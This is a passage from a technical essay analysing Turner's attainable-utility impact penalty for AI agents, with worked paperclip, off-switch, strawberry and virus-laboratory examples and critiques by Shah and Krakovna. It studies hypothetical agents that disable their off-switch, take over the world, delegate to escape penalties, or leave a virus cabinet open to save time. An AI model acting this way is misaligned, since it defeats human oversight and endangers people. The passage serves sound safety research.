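In the example, $\lambda$ has to be above 72, which nobody could know without calculating the value of every plan. Turner proposes starting with a very large $\lambda$, at which the agent does almost nothing, and lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful. He worked out when this is safe in a post published two days before the equations.

The agent chooses among whole plans, picking the one with the highest $u - \lambda I$. Here $u$ is the plan's utility, the total discounted reward it earns, and $I$ is its impact, the total discounted penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$.

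He illustrates this with a choice between two jobs. Mowing a lawn pays \$20 and takes an hour, and a newspaper route pays \$45 and takes four hours. The money is the utility, the hours are the impact, and $\lambda$ is the value of an hour of your time. At \$11.25 an hour, the newspaper route just breaks even, but you would choose to mow the lawn because it leaves you \$8.75 better off. You switch to the newspaper route only when your time is worth less than \$8.33 an hour, because the three extra hours are then worth less than the extra \$25.

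The same thing happens with the factory. It breaks even against waiting at $\lambda = 81$, but by then the agent already has a plan worth 10. In general, a plan with more utility and more impact overtakes the current one when

$$\lambda < \frac{u_{\text{new}} - u_{\text{old}}}{I_{\text{new}} - I_{\text{old}}},$$

and for the factory this gives $(90-10)/(10/9) = 72$.

The designers need the useful plans to appear well before the catastrophic ones as they lower $\lambda$. Turner derived a condition that guarantees this and doesn't require a list of all the plans. Suppose that utility runs from 0 to 1, doing nothing has no impact, no reasonable plan has an impact above 1, and every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10. Suppose also that the best reasonable plan has 0.3 more utility than the worst one the designers would accept.

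A catastrophe gains at most 1 in utility and receives a penalty of at least $10\lambda$, so it can't beat doing nothing until $\lambda$ falls to 0.1. The best reasonable plan receives a penalty of at most $\lambda$, so once $\lambda$ is below 0.3, it beats every plan that falls short of what the designers would accept. Between 0.3 and 0.1, the agent acts usefully without causing a catastrophe. The designers can therefore lower $\lambda$ too far by a factor of three before a catastrophe could become optimal. If the worst acceptable plan has a utility of 0.4, a sharper version of the argument gives a factor of 4.5.

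When a reader objected that the trade-off might be hard to tune, Turner referred to this result. The designers only need a lower bound on how much more impact catastrophes have than reasonable plans, and a rough idea of how much utility reasonable plans offer. They don't need to know how extreme a catastrophe could be.

Another commenter imagined a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$, which would be attractive at almost any penalty weight. Turner replied that his result assumes a utility between 0 and 1. Designers therefore have to bound the goal's utility. If the agent is rewarded for every paperclip, with no limit on the number of paperclips, its utility is unbounded unless discounting and the agent's circumstances limit it.

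Turner also posed a puzzle about a team that has proved it has a wide safety margin and decides to start at 1. The plan is unsafe because the margin is relative. It shows how far apart the useful and the catastrophic plans are, but not whether 1 is already past both. The number's meaning also depends on the units. If the designers score each clip at 2 instead of 1, the threshold in our example moves from 72 to 144. Turner suggested using a tiny impact as the unit, such as that of making one paperclip. That example wouldn't work under equation 5, because a clip made by hand has no measured impact.

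The method's success then depends on whether equation 5 gives catastrophes at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans, as Turner hoped it would. The formula depends only on the agent's best plan, and this sometimes works well. If our agent spends a step making a tool that doubles the speed of its handwork, the penalty is zero, because its best plan is still to build the factory and the tool doesn't improve that plan. The agent can therefore become mildly more efficient, which is roughly what Turner wanted.

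But the same feature can leave a dangerous plan unpenalized. Suppose the agent has only one site, where it can build either the ten-clip factory or a factory that makes 1,000 clips per step. Its attainable utility is then 9,000, from the large factory. If it builds the small one, it loses the site and its attainable utility drops to 100. Equation 5 treats this as a loss of ability, so the penalty is zero, although the agent now makes ten times as many clips as it could by hand. If the small factory would poison a town's water, the poisoning has no measured impact, and raising $\lambda$ doesn't help. A high $\lambda$ makes the agent prefer the small factory to the large one. Turner's condition therefore fails whenever a catastrophic plan is far enough below the agent's best plan.

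### The off-switch test

Turner tested equation 5 in a single environment, an off-switch level from the 2019 experiments. The level is a grid world with about 19 states. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, but it can't get there without disabling its off-switch, which otherwise ends the level after two steps. The designers would rather the agent left the switch alone, even though it would then fail its task.

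The simplest earlier version of AUP, which uses auxiliary goals and looks only one step ahead, disables the switch whenever $\lambda$ is at most 1. Turner and colleagues explain this with survival as the auxiliary goal. At $\gamma = 0.9$, disabling the switch immediately gives a survival value of 10. Waiting one step gives 9, because the agent can still disable the switch on the second step. The difference is only 1, whereas a comparison with being shut down would give a difference of 10. The one large penalty comes when the agent reaches the goal and ends the level, which reduces all its auxiliary values to zero. That penalty is $\lambda$, so the agent receives $1 - \lambda$ for finishing, which is worthwhile until $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

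With equation 5, the agent disables the switch only when $\lambda$ is at most 0.125. Reaching the goal now counts as a loss of ability and incurs no penalty. According to Turner, the agent is penalized for following the best policy for $R$ on the way to the goal.

An agent that accepts being switched off at an eighth of the penalty weight may not be safer, because the penalty can also deter it from walking to its goal. In an empty corridor with no off-switch and the goal nine steps away, each of the first eight steps is the agent's best move and earns nothing, so equation 5 gives each a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$. The ninth step earns 1 and has no penalty. If $\gamma$ is close to 1, the penalties total about $8\lambda$, so the agent stays where it is unless $\lambda$ is below about 0.125. If the route in Turner's level includes eight such steps, they would explain his number without any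 reference to the off-switch.

An agent that never does anything would pass this level, since the best outcome is to give up on the goal. So we can't tell from the result whether the penalty makes an agent accept shutdown or just makes it reluctant to walk anywhere. The improvement also doesn't depend on dropping the auxiliary goals, since a version that kept them and compared waiting and acting over nine steps left the switch alone at $\lambda = 0.67$.

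Victoria Krakovna, who had led the work on relative reachability, made a similar complaint when the equations came out. She suggested a test in which the agent can put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, do so while taking over the world, or do nothing. The designers could then see whether some penalty weight produces the modest plan, or whether the agent switches directly from doing nothing to taking over as the weight changes. Turner agreed that more experiments would be useful and that it would be fair to say the method had not been thoroughly validated. His post lists as an open question whether equation 5 encourages mild behavior in richer environments.

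No later test seems to answer it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied AUP to large, randomly generated worlds, but with a random auxiliary goal instead of the agent's own. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi makes an extended form of AUP one of five separate parts of an agent's utility and proves theorems about when such an agent stays correctable. The proofs concern the five parts together, with deference to people ranked separately from low impact, so they don't show how equation 5 would behave alone. Researchers who build on AUP have mostly kept what Turner removed. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026, still defines AUP with a set of auxiliary goals that the designer supplies and still penalizes losses as well as gains.

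### If reward doesn't specify a goal

The equations describe an agent that knows $R_{\text{AUP}}$ and chooses whatever maximizes it. The post with these equations now begins with the same warning that Turner added to his 2018 post, against reading reward functions as specifying a trained system's goals. If he is right, a system trained on $R_{\text{AUP}}$ won't necessarily try to maximize it.

How much this matters depends on how designers use the formula. If a program lists possible plans, scores each one with equation 5 and carries out the highest-scoring plan, then the formula is its goal, and it will behave as the equations predict as long as its estimates are accurate.

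The same formula can instead be used to train a neural network. With $\lambda = 100$, an agent that tries building the factory during training receives a penalty of about 111 on that step, and training makes it less likely to build in similar situations. An agent that never tries building never receives the penalty, so it learns nothing about factories from it. In either case, the agent's behavior in a new place depends on what it learned from the situations it met in training. It might have learned to avoid gaining power, or only to avoid the kind of factory it saw.

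This weakens both arguments that equation 5 is safe. The upper bound compares the best possible policy for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ with the best possible policy for $R$, and a trained system may follow neither. The tuning argument assumes that the agent follows the optimal plan for each value of $\lambda$, so that lowering $\lambda$ a little can't take it past the safety margin. A trained system could change its behavior at some other point, or keep behavior it learned at an earlier value of $\lambda$.

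Turner's critics have replied that some systems do plan with a model of what will earn reward. One commenter in 2026 thought that some of OpenAI's models reason fairly competently about how a grader will score them. The original analysis is more accurate for such systems, and the worry that they will look for ways around the penalty is more justified.

*RLVP* (2026) tests training with penalties for violations that a program can verify. The full method, which combined the penalty with a credit for compliance and demonstrations of compliant behavior, consistently gave high task success and almost no violations. But when the researchers trained on the penalty with no reward for the task, success fell to zero in every run because the policy learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful.

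Starting with a very large $\lambda$ can make it hard for a system to learn useful work later. Turner expects inaction at first and regards it as the safe end of the scale, which is reasonable for a planner that recalculates everything when $\lambda$ changes. But a system that has been learning to do nothing may have few examples of useful work to learn from when the penalty is reduced. The penalties in *RLVP* are also much easier to calculate than Turner's, because a program can check whether a violation happened. Equation 5 requires the best value that any policy could achieve from each state, which designers can calculate exactly only in small models such as the paperclip example.

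## Can an agent pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it?

Most work is preparation. When a cook makes dinner, each step leaves her better able to serve it. Rohin Shah thought this left Turner's instruction with almost no meaning. He argued that optimizing for something means acting over time to get as much of it as possible, while becoming more able to optimize for it means acting now so that you can get more of it later. The two differ only in actions that bring an immediate reward. An agent restricted to those actions would be short-sighted, and Shah thought this would make an AI system too limited to be useful.

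### The factory manager

Turner answered with the example of a factory manager. The owner tells her to make a lot of paperclips this month, but says he will fire her if he finds out she has increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. The manager knows what to do, and she can even plan ahead and prevent problems, as long as capacity stays the same.

He also compared three plans:

- Make 10 paperclips a day.
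- Make 10 paperclips a day, but also take over the planet and control a paperclip business that could make millions a day and never does.
- Take over the planet and make millions of paperclips a day.

The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips, but almost anyone would say that the agent in the second plan has become far more able to make them. How much an agent achieves is therefore different from how much it could achieve, and it makes sense to want to limit how much it could achieve.

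Shah replied that the manager's instructions make sense only because the owner has named the forbidden things and people understand what "upgrading machines" means. Even so, he couldn't tell what else the instructions ruled out. He was unsure whether the manager would be increasing capacity if she repaired a broken machine, bought a new factory, forced the workers to work longer hours, produced propaganda that persuaded other people to give her paperclips, or found a different source of steel that reduced the defect rate.

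Whether the repair counts as a gain in ability depends on the baseline. It only restores what the factory could already do at the start of the month. But under Turner's equations the baseline would be leaving the machine broken, and the repair is a gain relative to that.

Shah then asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. A factory can be kept at its present size, but every informative experiment leaves researchers better able to find a cure, and without such experiments they would never find one. Turner said these were good questions and put off a fuller answer, though he still had the intuition that the idea had some merit.

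The manager can produce paperclips all month without becoming more able to produce them, because somebody built the factory before she arrived. The instruction is reasonably clear for routine production like hers. Shah's objection is much harder to answer for research, or for any other task where the only reward comes after long preparation.

### What the formulas penalize

Shah also analyzed the equations. He assumed that nothing happens at random and that reward depends only on the state the agent is in, so every action available in a state earns the same immediate reward $r$. Equation 5, Turner's final version, divides the gain in attainable utility by the disadvantage of waiting. If the best action leads to $s'$ and waiting leads to $s''$, that disadvantage is

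$$V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\varnothing) = [r + \gamma V^*(s')] - [r + \gamma V^*(s'')] = \gamma\,[V^*(s') - V^*(s'')].$$

The gain from the best action is $V^*(s') - V^*(s'')$, so its penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$ regardless of the stakes. This was true of the paperclip factory because neither building it nor waiting earned any reward. Under Shah's assumptions, it is true of every step of an optimal plan, provided that waiting would be worse.

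By the same calculation, an action that brings half the improvement of the best one has half the penalty. Equation 5 therefore penalizes each action according to where it falls between waiting and the best available action, regardless of whether that best action is sweeping the floor or seizing a power station.

Shah added up these penalties over an endless optimal plan and got an infinite total. He concluded that the agent could never settle into its best plan, whatever the task was. But his sum leaves out the discount factors, which apply to penalties as well as rewards. With them the total is finite:

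$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\frac{\lambda}{\gamma} = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}.$$

The agent will follow its best plan if the plan's discounted average reward per step exceeds that of waiting by more than $\lambda/\gamma$. So Shah's conclusion is too strong, but his complaint still applies, because he thought a plan should be judged by whether it gains power, and that isn't part of this condition.

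Shah blamed the denominator and removed it, so that the penalty is $\lambda$ times the rise in attainable utility. He also assumed that waiting leaves the entire environment unchanged, and that the agent never takes an action that leaves it with lower attainable utility than waiting would. A move from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ then has a penalty of $\lambda\,[V^*(s_{i+1}) - V^*(s_i)]$.

When we add up these penalties, the value of each state after the first appears twice. It counts against the agent when the agent enters the state, and in the agent's favor one step later, when discounting has made it slightly smaller. The two almost cancel. What remains, apart from a constant that no choice affects, is

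$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^i\,\big[R(s_i) - k\,V^*(s_i)\big], \qquad k = \frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

This is an ordinary reward with a penalty proportional to $V^*(s)$, so the agent loses more reward in states that are better for its own goal.

Suppose a workshop has room for ten machines, each machine makes one clip per step by itself, and the agent can install one machine per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first machine raises the agent's attainable utility by about 6.5. The tenth raises it by only 1, because an agent with nine machines could already install the tenth on its next step. Each machine adds the same output, but the later ones incur a smaller penalty, so if the early ones are worth installing, the later ones are too. The agent therefore installs all ten machines when the penalty weight $\lambda$ is below about 1.94 and none when it is above.

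Equation 5 gives the same all-or-nothing result here, with the switch at 8.1. If later machines added less output than earlier ones, the equation could stop the agent partway, but only by blocking the small improvements and allowing the large ones. Victoria Krakovna had suspected something like this. She thought a penalty based on the agent's own reward directly opposes that reward, so the agent either does nothing or just optimizes its reward, depending on $\lambda$.

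### Fetching the wire

A reader asked Turner what happens when an agent can only earn a reward several steps after it starts work. For example, a paperclip robot might have to spend its first step moving an arm toward the wire. Turner first replied that an optimal agent maximizes the sum of its rewards over time, so a step that earns nothing can still be worth taking. This is true, but his reply didn't account for the penalty for that step.

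Suppose the agent has no factory and no way to build one. Each clip needs a piece of wire. Fetching the wire takes one step and earns nothing, and bending it into a clip takes another step and earns 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attainable utilities with and without wire are

$$V^*_{\text{wire}} = 1 + 0.9\,V^*_{\text{none}}, \qquad V^*_{\text{none}} = 0.9\,V^*_{\text{wire}},$$

which gives 5.26 with wire and 4.74 without. Fetching the wire therefore raises attainable utility by 0.526. The disadvantage of waiting is $4.74 - 0.9 \times 4.74 = 0.474$, so the penalty under equation 5 is

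$$\lambda \times \frac{0.526}{0.474} = 1.11\lambda.$$

Bending the wire uses it up, which counts as a loss of ability and has no penalty. The clip comes one step after the fetching, so it is worth 0.9 when the agent decides whether to fetch. Fetching is worthwhile only if $0.9 > 1.11\lambda$, so the agent stops working once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.81.

By comparison, it took a $\lambda$ of 72 to make the agent in the earlier example work by hand instead of building a factory. That is 89 times the weight at which this agent stops making clips. The size of the gap depends on what the formula divides by, but the order doesn't change:

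| The gain is divided by | Agent stops fetching wire above | Agent gives up the factory above |
|---|---|---|
| The value of waiting | 7.29 | 648 |
| The disadvantage of waiting | 0.81 | 72 |
| Nothing | 1.71 | 8 |

Combining these two workplaces gives a stranger result. Suppose the agent needs wire to make clips by hand but can also build the ten-clip factory, which supplies its own wire. Building the factory is its best plan whether or not it has wire, so its attainable utility is 90 either way and fetching wire has no penalty. At $\lambda = 100$, the agent fetches wire and makes clips by hand, as the designers hoped.

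Then somebody sells the factory site, which removes the agent's more drastic option. Its attainable utility falls to 4.74 and the penalty for fetching wire is now 111, so the agent stops doing even the modest job.

Designers could reward the intermediate steps, a technique called *reward shaping*. A reward of 1 for each fetch would remove the penalty in the wire example, because the agent would be equally well placed with and without wire. But the designers have to know in advance that fetching wire is a useful step. The reader pointed out that they couldn't do this for a new machine that only the agent had thought of. The reader suspected that the agent would end up doing whatever a person thought best at each step, and asked what it could do that an imitation of a person couldn't.

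Turner didn't think imitation was the right comparison. He had wanted an agent that carries out plans with the resources it has and receives a serious penalty for gaining more. He compared it to a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. He admitted that the equations don't fully capture this, and he called it weird that equation 5 penalizes the agent for moving toward its objective. Over the previous year, he said, he had come to think that penalizing gains in the agent's *average* attainable utility over many goals gives more sensible incentives than penalizing gains for its own goal, though he still thought there might be a good way to do the latter.

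### An agent that foresees everything

Fetching wire raises attainable utility by a ninth, from 4.74 to 5.26. Building the factory also raises it by a ninth, from 90 to 100, even though the factory makes ten clips per step and the agent could make only one by hand. The increase is no larger because $V^*$ is the value of the best plan, which already included the factory. An optimal agent's attainable utility therefore includes its future gains in power before it makes them.

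Shah raised a more general version of this problem. In Turner's informal theory, an agent feels impact when its beliefs about what it can achieve change. But if the world is deterministic and the agent predicts it perfectly, those beliefs never change while it carries out its best plan. The agent could therefore take over the planet as planned without ever finding that its power had changed. Shah added that this was fine in practice, because nobody will have such an agent.

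Equation 5 avoids a penalty of zero by comparing the best action with a wasted step. When the box-moving robot gets one square closer to its goal, it has no prediction error, but its penalty under equation 5 is $\lambda/\gamma$ because waiting would have left it one square further back. This penalty measures the time the robot would have lost by waiting, which is a poor guide to its power.

According to Shah, AUP can get its safety in two ways. One is to use auxiliary goals. An agent that pursues paperclips isn't following the best policy for those other goals, so its ability to achieve them changes as it acts, even if it predicts everything. He thought this was quite a good proxy for power, though an agent might find ways around it. The other is to compare the agent's real beliefs with some "dumber" ones, such as what it could achieve after a period of inaction. Dropping the auxiliary goals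 gives up the first way and leaves, in Shah's words, "optimize for R, but don't optimize for long-term R".

Turner replied that his conceptual proposal concerns power in the intuitive sense. If an agent gains a lot of money, people would say it has become more powerful, even if it had foreseen the gain. He suggested that this sense of power has to do with easily exploitable opportunities, meaning ones that an actor of roughly human intelligence could notice and use.

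This reply is promising if we measure ability by what a planner could achieve if it never thought of building factories. Before the agent builds the factory, this planner could earn 10 by hand. Afterwards it could earn 100, because the factory is already running. The measured gain from building the factory is now 90 instead of 10, while the gain from fetching wire is still 0.526. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the gain, with no division, the agent gives up the factory once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.89 and keeps fetching wire until $\lambda$ exceeds 1.71. A weight of 1.2 gives the right behavior in both workplaces, whereas no weight does so with $V^*$ under any of the three scalings in the table.

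It is difficult to choose which options the limited planner can consider. The advantage disappears if they include factories, but leaving out fetching wire may lead to heavy penalties for routine work. This example supports Shah's expectation that a comparison with dumber beliefs would work quite differently from one environment to another.

Shah also objected that appealing to human intuition makes the problem too easy. If designers may tell a machine not to gain power "as people understand it", they may as well tell it to be nice, to follow norms or to do what they mean. Turner answered that power doesn't depend on human values in particular. Shah replied that obedience and preserving human autonomy don't either, and that both, like a penalty on power, require the machine to have some information about people. The main difference he saw was that power offers more hope of being formalized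 without mentioning people, but such a formalization would face his original objection again.

Turner responded that it is still useful to know whether penalizing power, in the intuitive sense, *would* solve the problem, especially since many intuitions about power can be written as formulas. He later said he had only been arguing that the concept was correct, and that this should make people just slightly more optimistic about any implementation for a superintelligent system.

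### Settling for enough

Shah thought that AUP without auxiliary goals had more in common with two existing ideas, *satisficing* and *quantilization*, than with measuring impact. He said he would rather use one of those because they are simpler and easier to understand.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing". *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes it as behavior organized around an aspiration level instead of an optimum. A satisficer making paperclips with an aspiration level of 100 has no reason to prefer a plan that makes a million. But in the paper's model, an agent whose aspiration level is unrealistically high keeps exploring and never settles on an option.

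Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization as a way to make satisficing precise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the method starts with a distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. It sorts the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction.

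Picking from the top tenth makes any action at most ten times as likely as it was under the original distribution. This gives Taylor's bound, which is that the expected harm is at most 10 times what it would be if the agent drew from that whole distribution, or 100 times for the top 1%. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a quantilizer that uses the top tenth will do it at most once in 100,000. This holds even if the designers haven't listed the possible disasters. Equation 5 has no comparable guarantee, because a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$ does not measure how much harm an action could do.

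A satisficer could meet its target by building a maximizer and leaving the work to it. A quantilizer avoids this if the original distribution makes such delegation very unlikely, so its safety depends heavily on that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers too. Choosing from a smaller top fraction seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the agent suddenly fails.

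Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and the bound suggests why long tasks are risky. If an agent quantilizes ten decisions in a row, choosing each action from the top tenth, a particular sequence of actions can become up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the original distribution, and a bound that large offers no protection.

Turner's later work also counts against satisficing. He extended his theorems on power to agents that choose at random among all the outcomes they consider good enough. If gaining power makes more outcomes possible, then for most ways of rearranging utilities over outcomes, more of the good-enough outcomes also require power. When two outcomes require power and one doesn't, such an agent "tends to" be at least twice as likely to choose one of the two as to choose the third. This result relies on counting rearrangements, so Thorstad's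 doubts about that method also apply to it.

The result covers quantilizers only if they start from a uniform distribution over plans. A distribution based on human behavior isn't uniform, since people rarely try to take over anything. Turner suggested that this makes imitating people less likely to lead to catastrophe. Quantilization from human behavior therefore seems a better alternative to equation 5 than satisficing, at least for short tasks that people already do reasonably well.

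Other researchers have tried to design agents that don't maximize at all. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) proposes an agent that aims to bring the expected totals on several measures into an acceptable range, and chooses among the ways of doing so by criteria such as safety. The agent never combines the measures into one score, so the designers have to express any trade-offs between them in the range.

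### Restricting its own future actions

Delegation is a problem for equation 5 too. A commenter called Ofer first noticed this, and Stuart Armstrong developed the argument. An agent that can restrict its own future actions can change its attainable utility without making the world safer, for instance if something else pursues the goal in its place. The comparison with inaction makes this worse, because an agent that is doing nothing receives no penalty, whatever it set in motion earlier. Armstrong considered the agent's ability to restrict itself the fundamental issue. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no reason to restrict itself. The problem had remained after all his other changes to the formula, which he took as some evidence, though not strong, that it was harder than the ones he had fixed.

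### The strawberry test

Turner often asked himself what design would make a superintelligent agent put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. With her strawberry test, Krakovna wanted to know whether his penalty produces this behavior at any value of $\lambda$, or whether the agent only switches between taking over and doing nothing.

We can apply equation 5 to a simple version. Suppose the agent earns 1 for getting the strawberry onto the plate, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that we can ignore discounting in the totals. If the agent just does the task, somebody might interfere, so it succeeds 90% of the time. If it first spends one extra step taking over the world, it always succeeds.

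Every step toward the strawberry has a penalty of about $\lambda$, and so does the step that takes over the world, because each brings the agent one step closer to completing its best plan. Placing the strawberry ends the task and has no penalty. If the strawberry is $n$ steps away, the modest plan is worth $0.9 - n\lambda$ and the takeover is worth $1 - (n+1)\lambda$.

| What the agent does | Strawberry 3 steps away | Strawberry 20 steps away |
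|---|---|---|
| Takes over, then places it | $\lambda$ below 0.1 | $\lambda$ below 0.048 |
| Only places it | $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 | never |
| Nothing | $\lambda$ above 0.3 | $\lambda$ above 0.048 |

The agent passes the test when the strawberry is nearby, but behaves as Krakovna feared when it is distant. If taking over the world takes ten steps instead of one, the agent also passes with the distant strawberry, for $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.045. In this version the penalty depends on how many steps each plan takes, so the agent avoids a slow takeover more readily than a quick one, regardless of how much power either would bring. Equation 5 could therefore look successful or useless depending on the layout of a single level, and a fair test would have to vary the distances.

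Nobody appears to have published such a test. The experiments in Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, use auxiliary goals.

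## Which harms leave the agent's power unchanged?

In the strawberry test, the outcome to avoid is a takeover, but an agent could also burn down the kitchen while fetching the strawberry and still leave people in charge of the world. Equation 5 penalizes only increases in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, so it doesn't penalize harms that leave this ability unchanged or reduce it.

| Harm | Agent's attainable utility | Penalty under equation 5 |
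|---|---|---|
| A robot breaks a vase on its way across a room | Unchanged | None |
| A Pebblehoarder digs up a cemetery for its gravel | Unchanged or slightly lower | None |
| A laboratory's AI system lets a virus escape | Unchanged | None |
| A paperclip agent melts down a town's railway | Much lower | None |
| A paperclip agent seizes a power station to run its factory | Higher | Yes |

In the cemetery case, the families lose something they can't replace, but XYZ can collect pebbles as well as before. The opposite happened when all the pebbles turned to obsidian and the Pebblehoarders lost everything without humans losing anything.

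Turner thinks that most human catastrophes would hurt nearly any agent in our position, whatever it valued. He considers a psychological trauma that leaves people unable to find value in life but doesn't affect trout or machines. Those people would also be worse at surviving or at building red cubes, so they have lost ability in general. This seems right, but a machine isn't in our position. A disease that kills humans is an objective catastrophe for anything with a human body, but a computer doesn't have one, so its power can stay the same even when humans lose theirs.

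The penalty can even cause damage. Suppose the paperclip agent needs the town's railway to supply its factory, but it could instead melt the rails to make 5 clips immediately, and after that it could only make clips by hand. With $\gamma = 0.9$, melting the rails is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$ and the factory is worth 90, so an agent without a penalty leaves the railway alone. At $\lambda = 100$, the penalty makes the factory's value negative. Working by hand is worth only 10, so the agent does best by melting the rails. An agent normally has a reason to protect whatever its plans require, but a heavy penalty removes that reason by ruling out the plans.

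### The virus laboratory

Krakovna gave a much more serious example in her discussion with Turner. A general AI system tasked with developing new viruses in a synthetic biology laboratory accidentally lets one escape, causing a pandemic that could kill most or all life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't make the system better at designing viruses, a penalty for improving that ability won't apply. Reading a biology textbook does improve it, so the system would receive a penalty for reading the textbook but not for causing the pandemic.

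To check this with numbers, suppose the system gets a reward of 1 for each virus it designs and can design one per step. It can spend one step reading a textbook, after which it designs two per step. It can also spend a step sealing the cabinet before designing each virus, and if it doesn't, the virus has a small chance of escaping. The laboratory runs itself and would keep running through a pandemic.

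With $\gamma = 0.9$, the system's attainable utility is 18 before it reads the textbook and 20 afterwards. The penalty for reading is

$$\lambda\,\frac{20 - 18}{18 - 0.9 \times 18} = 1.11\lambda,$$

and the system gives up the textbook once $\lambda$ exceeds 7.2. Designing a virus with the cabinet open leaves its attainable utility at 18, the same as waiting, so the penalty is zero. Sealing the cabinet has no penalty either, but it takes time. Without the textbook, the system earns a total of 10 if it never seals the cabinet and only 4.74 if it always does. It therefore leaves the cabinet open at every penalty weight.

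Krakovna also pointed out that people already worry about pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, none of which requires anyone to take over the world. She inferred that a superintelligent system could trigger one of them fairly easily, and she wasn't convinced that the catastrophic convergence conjecture (CCC) holds.

Turner's general answer to accidents is that they don't help the machine. This works if the system has made a mistake, such as wrongly believing the cabinet is shut. It doesn't work for the system in the calculation, which knows the risk and accepts it because sealing the cabinet would slow it down. That system's best policy is catastrophic even though it isn't seeking power and its goal isn't evil.

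That contradicts the strong reading of the conjecture, but not the published wording, which includes "tend to". In a footnote at the end of the sequence, Turner divided catastrophes into those that a goal directly rewards and those it encourages through power-seeking, and noted that Krakovna had given intuitions against this division. The escaped virus belongs to neither group. The system is rewarded for the time it saves by not preventing the escape, not for the escape itself. Since most precautions take time or other resources, this kind of neglect could be common.

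### Machines that copy themselves

In 2021, the reader who asked Turner about fetching the wire also described an agent that builds tiny self-replicating machines to make a pile of paperclips. Engineering a way to stop the replication would take time, so the agent doesn't do it, and the machines consume the world. The reader thought AUP with several auxiliary goals would probably prevent this. If AUP used only the agent's own goal, the agent might put a barrier around its paperclip equipment and let the machines consume everything else.

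Equation 5 handles this case better than it handles the virus, because the agent wants what the machines produce. Suppose the machines make 100 clips per step once the agent releases them. Releasing them is then worth $0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$ before the penalty. This is the agent's best move, so Equation 5 penalizes it by $1.11\lambda$. If the agent can also make one clip per step by hand, it prefers handwork once $\lambda$ exceeds 801. Designers who started with a very high $\lambda$ and lowered it slowly would therefore see the agent choose handwork before they saw it release the machines.

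But the penalty doesn't encourage the agent to add the stopping mechanism. If adding it takes one extra step, it delays everything after it by one step, so the safer plan is worth $0.9 \times (900 - 1.11\lambda)$. This is less than $900 - 1.11\lambda$ whenever releasing the machines is worthwhile, so the agent either doesn't release them or releases them without a way to stop them.

The reader also doubted that turning the world into paperclips would count as a gain in power, because the agent might not control the machines and would afterwards have only paperclips to work with. Under equation 5, whether it counts depends on when the reward arrives. If the clips appear over many steps, releasing the machines raises the agent's attainable utility compared with waiting, and the penalty applies. If the machines finish within a single step, the agent gets an enormous immediate reward and can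 achieve less afterwards, so there is no penalty.

### Which of Turner's replies cover accidents?

Turner told Krakovna that he had been thinking about superintelligent systems, for which power-seeking might be the main way to affect the world. He argued that if researchers can't deal with power-seeking, they can't deal with it and smaller side effects together. That is a good reason to work on power-seeking first, but it doesn't help with the virus, which is neither small nor a result of power-seeking.

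Turner also expected an intelligent system to avoid smaller harms, such as breaking vases, because it would realize that they get it into trouble. He calls such reasons "approval incentives". They apply as long as people still have power over the agent and can switch it off. The penalty would help preserve these incentives by discouraging the agent from gaining power over people.

This is the only one of Turner's replies that could cover accidents, but only if someone notices the damage, traces it to the agent and switches the agent off, and the agent loses something by being switched off. A robot whose only reward is for delivering a box loses nothing if its owner finds the broken vase after the delivery.

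Even when all the conditions hold, the deterrent depends on how much the *agent* loses. Suppose that people switch off the virus system as soon as something escapes, and that the system has no textbook left to read. If the chance of an escape is $q$ per virus, working with the cabinet open is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.9(1-q)}.$$

If we ignore the penalty, this is better than the 4.74 for careful work unless $q$ is above about 12%. A system that expects to cause a pandemic once in every hundred viruses would therefore still leave the cabinet open, because in a pandemic it would lose only its future rewards from designing viruses.

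Equation 5 makes this worse. Once an escape can lead to a shutdown, sealing the cabinet makes the system more likely to stay on, which counts as a gain in ability. At $q = 20\%$, sealing the cabinet is the system's best move, so the full penalty of $1.11\lambda$ applies each time. Careful work is then worth $4.74 - 5.85\lambda$, compared with 3.57 for careless work, which has no penalty. The system stops sealing the cabinet once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2, far below the 7.2 needed to stop it from reading a textbook.

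This is a fault in the equation more than in Turner's idea, which was meant to allow basic precautions. But it means approval incentives and equation 5 can conflict.

Turner's other reply concerned environments without other agents. Krakovna had predicted that a penalty based on the agent's own goal would do badly in SafeLife, a set of game levels for testing side effects. An agent there earns reward for one kind of pattern and can destroy green patterns that its reward function ignores. Turner agreed, and said this was because the CCC isn't relevant to SafeLife, where nobody competes with the agent for power. He suggested thinking of the agent as people's only means of affecting the level, so that it preserves their abilities by preserving its own ability to achieve various goals.

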